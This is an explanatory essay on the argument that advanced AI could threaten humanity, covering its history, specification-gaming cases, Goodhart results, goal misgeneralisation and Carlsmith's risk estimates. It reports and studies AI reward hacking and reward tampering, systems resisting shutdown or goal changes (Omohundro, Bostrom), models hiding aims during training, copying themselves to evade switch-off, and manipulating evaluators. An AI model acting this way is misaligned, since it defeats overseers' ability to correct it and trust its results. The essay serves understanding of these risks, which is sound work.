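# The argument that advanced AI threatens humanity, and the case for preparing before it exists

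## Narrow AI, general AI and the argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computers that behave intelligently, and also the name for the resulting systems, from chess programs to chatbots. Since the early 1950s, some of the people closest to computing have argued that such systems could one day endanger humanity. The version most newcomers meet starts from the observation that AI systems often do what someone told them to do but not what that person meant. The argument then turns to the damage this fault might do in far more capable systems, and concludes that people should start working on it before those systems exist. Kelsey Piper's article for the online magazine Vox, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), presented this argument to the general public when AI could do much less than it can now.

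### The terms

A narrow AI is good at one well-defined kind of task, such as chess or translation. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is still narrow. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of it.

Developers give a system an objective, which is a quantity to maximize, such as points in a game or clicks on an advertisement. What people want is rarely a quantity, so developers choose a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate how a system can satisfy the proxy without doing what people want. The owner wants a clean office and rewards the robot when it finds no messes. The robot can earn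 that reward by cleaning or by disabling its own vision.

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the system tries an action and receives a score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many rounds the system behaves skilfully, though nobody programmed the behaviour and often nobody can work it out from the settings. The behaviour can depart from what the developers intended in two ways. First, they may reward the wrong thing, so that the system scores well on the stated objective without achieving its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a test score. In one case that Piper retells, simulated creatures that earned points for the height of their feet grew into tall poles instead of learning to jump. Second, in what is called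 goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing but the system learns a different goal, one that happened to fit the training but leads to different behaviour in new situations.

Misalignment is a broad term for any difference between a system's aims or conduct and what its developers and users intend. It implies no malice. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because an objective that covers one aspect of a room in effect gives no weight to the rest. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the world that a robot should avoid damaging.

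An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) defines an existential threat slightly differently, as anything that could cause extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization. If people lived comfortably under machines they could never again overrule, they would have permanently lost control of their future, but civilization would not necessarily have declined.

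### The argument in six steps

1. AI systems pursue what people specified or what training taught them, which can differ from what people meant.
2. The gap does little harm while the systems are weak.
3. People can build general systems that are far more capable.
4. In those systems the same gap could be catastrophic.
5. Once they exist, there may be little time to correct them.
6. So work on the problem should begin beforehand.

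"Pursue" in step 1 describes conduct. A chess engine pursues checkmate in the sense that it picks the moves likeliest to bring it about, whether or not anything in it resembles desire. The point trips up able people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that as late as January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now files his old objections among the first-layer ones, those that come to mind at once and to which people who have studied the subject have long had answers. (Whether those answers hold is another matter, and Gowers himself remains unsure how worried to be.)

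Some steps depend on step 1 more than others do. If systems reliably pursued what people meant, contrary to step 1, there would be no gap between intention and behavior for greater capability to widen. General AI might still arrive, but the fault that steps 4 and 5 concern would not exist, and the call for early work would need other grounds, such as misuse by criminals or governments.

Step 2 is there to explain why a record of minor mishaps should not reassure anyone. If it were false because weak systems had already done great harm, the argument would be stronger, since few people would need persuading to start work. But the harm may have stayed small because engineers find faults and fix them, and the weakness of the systems may have had little to do with it. That would damage the argument, because a rise in capability alone would then give no reason to expect the catastrophe of step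 4, and the record of small mishaps would be evidence that ordinary correction works.

If nobody can build far more capable general systems (step 3), steps 4 and 5 don't apply to anything and the conclusion fails. If somebody can, but only in a century or two, the danger in step 4 is still real but the advice in step 6 is no longer urgent. Some of the sceptics Piper mentions held roughly this view in 2018. If powerful misaligned systems would do only bounded, repairable damage, contrary to step 4, then people could correct problems slowly, and the only early work needed would be the safety engineering that any industry does.

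The claim about time in step 5 deserves more attention than it usually gets. Someone can accept everything before it and still reject the conclusion, because people could wait until the systems exist, see how they go wrong, and use what they learn to fix them. Step 6 also depends on an unlisted assumption, that work done in advance is useful for systems nobody has yet seen. Some readers accept steps 1 to 5 but find step 6 too mild, and want development to slow or stop.

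Steps 4 and 5 use the words "could" and "may", which are strong enough because the argument is advice about acting under uncertainty. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation is right, but it would justify work against any remote danger to everyone alive, so it helps only if the probability is more than a guess and the work really lowers it. A low estimate of the risk doesn't rule out the case for preparing either. Piper quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, who thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to design precautions.

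### Where the argument came from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on BBC radio in 1951, Alan Turing proposed building a simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys that stood for pleasure and pain, a fair early sketch of training by reward. Turing said such machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". He thought we should expect them to take control at some stage. (Piper quotes the passage but credits it to the paper in which Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence.) The talk includes step 3 of the argument and a bleak ending, but no account of a faulty objective.

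In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described specification gaming decades before the term existed. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had watched checkers programs learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that scored well in the game but led to the nation's destruction. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

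He also gave an early form of step 5 that requires only a fast machine, not one cleverer than its makers. People may not understand what the machine did until long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

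I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" for what might follow once machines could design better machines. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Piper's quotation unfortunately leaves out that proviso, which contains the later problem of control. She does report that Good changed his mind. In notes from near the end of his life, he suspected that "survival" in his opening claim should read "extinction".

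Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, uses a chess-playing robot to explain why a misdirected machine could be dangerous and not merely useless. The robot takes whatever actions best serve its goal of winning at chess, and it can foresee their effects. Better algorithms would improve all its future play, so it has reason to improve itself. A change to its goal would set its future self to work on something else, so it has reason to protect the goal. It can't play chess without power, so it has reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. More energy, matter and computing would also help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. Most of this reasoning applies to other goals too. Later writers used the name instrumental convergence for the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same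 means useful. Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and whether it applies to real ones depends largely on how closely they come to resemble the single-minded planner in his example.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Piper quotes, he argued that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. This connects step 5 to step 4, because the system would remove the chance of a second attempt.

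Two years later Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the discussion back to practical research. They thought AI was likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial and that talk of superintelligence tended to be imprecise. They studied accidents, which they grouped by cause. The designer may write down the wrong objective. The designer may know the right objective but lack the resources to check the system against it often. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still act badly because of poor training data or a situation unlike its training. They expected such faults to matter more as systems learned increasingly by reward, worked in more complex surroundings and acted with less human oversight. They added that an agent may need some sophistication before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why so few people had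 studied the problem. This point connects step 2 of the argument to step 4 without relying on superintelligence.

Piper's article appeared on 21 December 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) noted that it quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell, two of the researchers who had shaped the argument's recent form. Little in the article was new, and Piper did not claim otherwise, but she set the parts of the argument in order. She based steps 1 and 2 on Campbell's view that the troubles of narrow AI are the big worry "writ small", step 3 on falling computing costs and Good's intelligence explosion, and step 4 on Omohundro's chess player. For step 5 she described a system that hides its intentions or copies itself elsewhere before anyone thinks to switch it off. She then described the state of the field, with an estimated 50 people in the world working full time on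 technical AI safety, and ended with a plea for "doing our homework", whether or not people should be afraid.

Three days later, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, called the article well written but misguided and focused its criticism on Omohundro's drives. This was a sensible target, because without some reason to expect a capable system to resist correction or gather resources, the step from small mishaps to catastrophe is only an analogy.

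### Piper's list of 2018, eight years on

To show how far off general AI still looked, Piper named tasks that AI could not do, such as entering an unfamiliar building and finding a particular person's desk. AI systems can now do the equivalent in software. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures whether an agent can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 99.9% on it and needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Real buildings are harder, and LeCun wrote in November 2026 that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

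Another item was to read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts. Today's language models can explain and apply the ideas in a book, which satisfies that item by the standard of 2018. Their ability to retain what they read is still limited, though. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists continual learning among the unsolved problems, as Tom's Guide noted in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), because a model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it encounters new information.

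Piper also called self-driving cars "mediocre under the best conditions". Driverless cars now carry paying customers, and one operator, Waymo, publishes research comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers. The AGI Society lists this comparison among the benchmarks for AI outside text. LeCun complains that no car yet drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. He is right, but that is a much higher standard than the one cars failed to meet in 2018.

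Some advances since then were on nobody's list of near prospects. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. But the breadth of single models matters more for the argument than any one feat. OpenAI's Astra writes software, browses the web and updates customer records. *GPT-6 Astra* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also showed it designing a circuit board and filling out a tax return. In 2018 each of these tasks would have been a separate research project. Astra scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, so it is still quite unreliable.

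### Whether general AI is already here

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither said what test he was using. OpenAI's charter reserves the name AGI for systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at most of the jobs that the economy pays for, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing.

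Part of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing how many kinds of task a system can attempt with how well it does them, a distinction George Musser (2026) draws in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about breadth, and he dates AGI to the moment when models acquired language, because people could then ask them to attempt almost anything. On his account, general AI is several years old and was not very intelligent at first. He observes that many other people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. To avoid a shifting standard, the forum post *AGI is Here* (2026) asks what would have counted as AGI in 2018, and answers that it was a system that could reason, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt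 at most human tasks. The post judges that the models of February 2026 clearly met all of these criteria except the last, which was open to debate.

Researchers also disagree about whether good performance is evidence of general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI has already reached that level. The philosophy site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their argument that fair comparisons, free of bias towards the human way of doing things, leave no other conclusion "by reasonable standards". Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had redefined AGI and mistaken success at individual tasks for intelligence itself. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks current systems lack efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent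 system would have read far less than a person has and would learn and reason better.

Test scores have not settled this. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% under the standard setup, which discards that reasoning after each move, as Business Standard explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate*. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison with people, who also keep their reasoning between moves. Even so, the test covers closed worlds with fixed rules, and the organisation that runs it declined to call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that any single test could settle the question. He told Information Age, for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

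If general AI means a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, the models of December 2026 are a borderline case. They are better than nearly everyone at mathematics, but they fall short at retaining what they learn and at long, messy tasks. Hassabis, who in December 2025 thought AGI might be five to ten years away, said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away.

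All this changes what "beforehand" can mean in step 6. In 2018 it meant before general AI, which plainly did not exist. That label now matters less than the two properties described in steps 4 and 5: the system is capable enough that its misdirected conduct could be catastrophic, and it is too fast or too resistant for people to correct in time. No public model has shown both. Preparation therefore means work done before such a system exists. The people doing it already have fairly general models to experiment on, which researchers in 2018 did not, but they may not have long. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, told an NDTV audience in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Companies also hold models stronger than those they sell. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about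 the equations of fluid flow, and said it came from a more capable internal model.

Step 2 is also out of date. When Piper wrote, she could say that the harm was limited because the systems were so limited. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and build working attacks on them largely by itself, and OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

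## The case that small failures of specification foreshadow large ones

Defenders of the argument care about the boat in the computer game because of why it went wrong, not because they think it was dangerous. Somebody needed a number to stand in for a purpose, and a search for high numbers found a way to score well without serving that purpose. This explanation doesn't depend on the system being weak or the task being a game, so defenders expect better search to find more such failures, and they expect the damage to depend on what the system has access to. The most careful version of the case that Piper popularized is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

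### Four classic cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

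The flipped Lego block comes from an experiment that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) retell in *Specification gaming*. The researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The underside of a stacked block sits one block's height above the table, but the underside of a block lying upside down is also high. Flipping a block is much easier than lifting it and lining it up, so the arm flipped it. Krakovna and her colleagues point out that a fuller objective would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, a condition that nobody would think of mentioning to a human helper.

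Researchers can avoid writing a formula for the reward by asking people to judge the results. In one such experiment, they wanted a simulated hand to grasp an object. People gave feedback on its attempts, a second model learned to predict their approval, and the hand earned reward for the predicted approval. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be grasping the object without ever touching it.

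The watering agent differs from these because its designers made the reward flawed on purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds laid out like chessboards, one of them a tomato garden. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its square, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The designers wanted the tomatoes watered, but they rewarded the agent for the number that looked watered to it. On one square, a bucket covers the agent's head and makes every tomato look watered, so an agent standing there collects the maximum reward while the plants dry out. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. Across the test worlds with this kind of mismatch, two leading learning algorithms of the time learned to earn high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score.

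Since the designers supplied the bucket, the garden can't show that such loopholes are common. It does isolate a difficulty that the other cases blur. An agent that can alter its own observations has nothing in its reward to tell it that the bucket is a cheat while, say, a switch that turned on a sprinkler would be a clever solution. (The fault has outlived the algorithms of 2017: Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found the language model GPT-5-mini gaming text versions of both the garden and a boat race.)

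### Why defenders see more than a list of bugs

Krakovna's list *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) gathers cases like these from scattered sources. She includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor, and by 2020 she and her colleagues had collected around 60. The list cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong, because nobody collects the runs that went as planned. It is useful because it shows the same pattern in systems with little else in common, from programs that learn to play games to programs that evolve by mutation and selection.

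The pattern is also older than computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares it to the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi. Its handler rewarded the wrong thing by giving it fish for each piece of rubbish it brought in, so the dolphin learned to hide rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tear off small pieces to hand over one at a time.

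Krakovna and colleagues attribute these failures to the specification of the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. As a learner, an agent that finds a loophole has done well. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal. The designers had foreseen neither solution. People call the move brilliant and the flipped block a cheat because they know what they wanted, but Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. An engineer who tried to fix these failures by suppressing unexpected solutions in general would therefore lose the good ones as well.

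Better algorithms can therefore make the same mistake in an objective more harmful. A very good algorithm will find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong objective permits, while a poor one may miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. Carlsmith adds that people want advanced AI largely because it will think of things they would not. If they cannot predict how a system will reach its objective, they also cannot predict how its method will differ from what they intended.

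Carlsmith grants that fixing loopholes one at a time works well for weak systems on narrow tasks, but it may not keep working for stronger systems on broader tasks. In another of Krakovna's cases, a simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the floor, exploiting a fault in the simulated physics. The real world has no simulator bugs, but designers still make assumptions about it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose designers took for granted that the software running the roads had no security holes. The designers never wrote this assumption down because it never occurred to them, and a sufficiently clever system might discover that it was false.

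A system in the real world can also interfere with the objective itself, because rewards are stored on computers and preferences are in people's heads. The traffic system could satisfy its users by giving good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Researchers call this interference reward tampering, and the bucket was a toy example of it.

### What selection does to an imperfect measure

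Simple arithmetic shows why the problem grows as the search widens, even when nobody cheats. Suppose each option has a true value V and a test score equal to V plus an error X. Let V and X be independent and standard normal, so each averages zero and falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. Someone tests a number of options and picks the highest-scoring one.

The best of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. The score V + X, which is value plus error, has √2 times the spread of either part, so the winning scores average about 2.18 and 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to that spread, so each makes up half of the winning score on average.

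| Options tested | Winner's true value | Winner's error | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The test is unbiased for any single option, but it overstates the value of the winner, because an option can win by having a large error in its favor as well as by being good. The overstatement doubles when the search grows from 10 options to 1,000, and the gap between the winner and the best available option also widens. Still, the winner's true value keeps rising. If all proxies behaved like this one, people should distrust the scores of highly optimized systems, but they would have no reason to stop optimizing.

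The alarming results occur only with a different kind of error. Suppose that one option in a thousand also contains a loophole that adds 100 points to its score but nothing to its true value. A search of 10 options will almost never include one, and the winner's true value still averages about 1.1. A search of 1,000 options has a 63% chance of including at least one, and then an option with a loophole wins regardless of its true value. Searching 100 times as many options therefore lowers the winner's average true value slightly, to about 1.0, while greatly raising its score.

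Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, they become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed one they do so more slowly, and when two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is very large. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the pass mark rises, the expected value of options that pass the test falls back to that of an option picked at random. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

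Kwa and colleagues also examined a safeguard used in training language models on human feedback. Developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting behaviour, hoping to keep it where the reward is accurate. The researchers show that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model could earn arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty and be no more useful than before. It would answer as usual nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something that the reward model wildly overrates. Those answers would be too rare to change its average behaviour much, but their scores would be high enough to dominate its average reward.

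"Catastrophic" is a technical term here, meaning that optimizing did no good. The resulting model is useless, which is very different from dangerous. Kwa and colleagues also found fairly reassuring evidence on real reward models. They tested two open ones on random text and on text from a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs with extremely high scores, they found only modest ones. However, they warn that error and value are probably not independent in practice, that heavy tails are common elsewhere, and that future sources of reward may have them. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

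### What happens to the things an objective omits

A proxy causes harm, and not just wasted effort, only if pursuing it reduces something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and space on the page are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designer settles for an objective that counts only revenue and engagement, since revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

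The best balance of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The objective counts only revenue and engagement, so its value is 10. If a system maximizes the objective and no amount can fall below zero, it will push revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and leave nothing for diversity or well-being. The objective rises from 10 to about 14, while the total benefit falls from 20 to about 14. The system does this without any hostility to well-being, because resources left on anything outside the objective could be used to raise its score a little more.

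That reasoning is the core of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. If the objective covers only some of the things people value, and the system optimizes until its state stops changing, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. How bad this is depends on how low the levels can go and how the goods trade off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, no quantity may grow without limit while the total benefit stays above a fixed level, so that plenty of one good cannot make up for ever-deeper losses of another.

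In the paper's simulation, the true benefit rises at first, levels off and then falls, because the early gains require giving up little else. A weak optimizer that stops early looks helpful, and its makers see no fault in the objective. This expresses mathematically the idea that the gap does little harm while systems are weak. The model makes the strong assumption that one fixed objective governs everything and that the system pursues it to the end. Human designers rarely leave an objective alone for that long, and the paper shows that if people can revise it at regular intervals as circumstances change, the system does produce value for them, even on pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour between revisions. This remedy works only while people can make those revisions.

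### A right reward and a wrong goal

Even a perfect objective would not guarantee that the system pursues it, because training selects for behaviour and does not give the system a purpose. Rudner and Toner distinguish between what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the finished system does. In goal misgeneralisation, what the system does differs from what the designer wrote down.

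DeepMind found a clear example by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it was accompanied by an expert that did this correctly. The agent learned that following the expert earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot just as skilfully, even though it could observe that its reward was now negative. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the agent still navigated competently, but towards the wrong goal.

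They found a similar failure in Gopher, an early language model. They showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before answering. It then handled problems with one unknown or three, but when a problem had none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" Every example had included a question, so the examples fit both a rule of asking for what is needed and a rule of always asking something before answering. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes another case, in which an agent had learned to open chests with keys. Once keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

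Carlsmith's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that passed on genes, yet people do not want to pass on genes for its own sake. They want sex, status and the avoidance of pain, which used to correlate with reproduction, and they use contraception. He also cites, second-hand, an experiment by Ackley and Littman in which simulated creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them.

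Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect more systems to learn substitutes for the intended goal. A substitute may be simpler than the real goal and therefore easier to learn, as pain is simpler than genetic fitness, and it may bring quicker feedback. A capable system with almost any goal might also behave well in training if good behaviour led to its release and to more influence afterwards. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe two imaginary general systems, one that shares its designers' goals and one that has different goals but knows they will penalize it for showing them. Both behave identically throughout training, so rewarding good behaviour cannot favour the honest one. Both Carlsmith and the DeepMind researchers acknowledge that how often training would produce the second kind is an open empirical question. Carlsmith notes that the system best at meeting some standard might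 be one that really cares about it, and that developers can look for bad goals by running hostile tests or studying a system's internals.

### From small harm to large

Rudner and Toner think specification faults are unlikely to do major harm while machine learning is limited to simple, closed-off uses. Engineers usually notice the faults early, and the damage is small when they don't. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because each of these protections weakens as systems improve.

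The boat could do little but steer. A system that writes software, sends messages and spends money has many more ways to raise any given score, including ways its designer would not think of. Its mistakes also affect more people. Facebook and YouTube, which a large part of the world uses, train their recommendation systems for the seemingly innocuous goal of keeping users engaged. Disinformation and extremist material can be very engaging for some people, and the systems repeated the boat's mistake by learning to serve it to them.

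Such a failure can also be much harder to spot than the boat's, which anyone would notice within ten seconds. Amazon's engineers took months to find out that an experimental hiring tool marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". They had taught it to favour applicants who resembled past recruits, most of whom were men. Carlsmith thinks more capable systems will make this worse, because human approval tracks good conduct only where people can follow what the system is doing. Where they can't, a system may earn approval by leaving out inconvenient facts or manipulating the people who judge it, much as the hovering hand fooled its evaluators through the camera angle.

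Finally, small failures are easier to reverse. OpenAI could restart the boat, but a more powerful system may do irreversible harm before anyone discovers the mistake. Russell asks readers to imagine a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the whole medical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to test millions of compounds.

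Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, put this example to the model GPT-4o and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligence would interpret its instructions less sensibly than today's chatbots do. He also thinks that varied training limits misgeneralisation, much as broad experience does in people. He agrees that some misalignment is to be expected, but thinks it need not be dangerous. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, for example, but would be unlikely to overthrow anyone because of it.

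This is a good reply to the story as Russell tells it. A system that understands ordinary language will probably not mistake "cure cancer" for "cure cancer at any cost". But Carlsmith had anticipated the point. He expects capable systems to know very well what people want, since they will need to know it to be useful. In his view, the difficulty is getting a system to act on that knowledge, and a model's statement about what it would do is weak evidence that it will. The green tea example still exposes a gap in the argument, because nothing in the classic cases or the mathematics shows that the errors that survive training will be dangerous ones. Defenders respond that power is useful for almost any goal, so many different errors would lead to the same dangerous conduct.

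### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into premises and assigns a probability to each. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true.

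| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 14% |
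| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The gaming examples and goal misgeneralisation mostly support the premise in the third row, which Carlsmith thought more likely false than true. He thought developers might make a lot of progress by training hard against any visible attempt to gain power, and that ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. A system would need fairly specific incentives to hide its aims successfully, and people will be watching for it. He was also unsure that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to the loss of everything, since the world would by then have had a clear warning.

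Multiplying the numbers is valid because each is conditional on the rows above it, but such numbers are hard to estimate. To fill in the fifth row, a person has to imagine a world in which the first four premises have come true, with deployed systems doing enormous damage despite everyone's precautions, and ask how likely that world is to recover. People tend to answer for a world more like their own, which makes the result too low. Adding rows also tends to lower the result, because few people like to write 98% beside a claim about the distant future, and five claims at 80% come to only 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

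The same arithmetic can also lower the estimated chance of survival. If survival needs five separate things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, its probability is 33%. Whichever outcome the author divides into steps will look unlikely. Carlsmith knew of these worries and tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six and had kept his numbers consistent. The product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that.

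Other people's estimates vary widely. Rohin Shah of DeepMind reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. Carlsmith's own low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The numbers are most useful for finding where people disagree. Shah, for instance, could say that he differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more hopeful about remedies.

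In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, and he kept that figure in a shorter version of the report for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Events since then have mainly affected the first two rows, as companies now compete to sell highly capable systems that plan and act. Treating both rows as certain and leaving the other 2021 estimates unchanged nearly doubles the 2021 total, to just under 10% (40% × 65% × 40% × 95%), without any new evidence that alignment is hard.

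Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than he thinks is typical at the company. He has some sympathy with the argument that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions, since "do not take over the world" is easy to write down. But he still expects some risk from systems that follow their instructions faithfully, just as Midas was given exactly what he asked for.

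## The case that these are ordinary engineering faults

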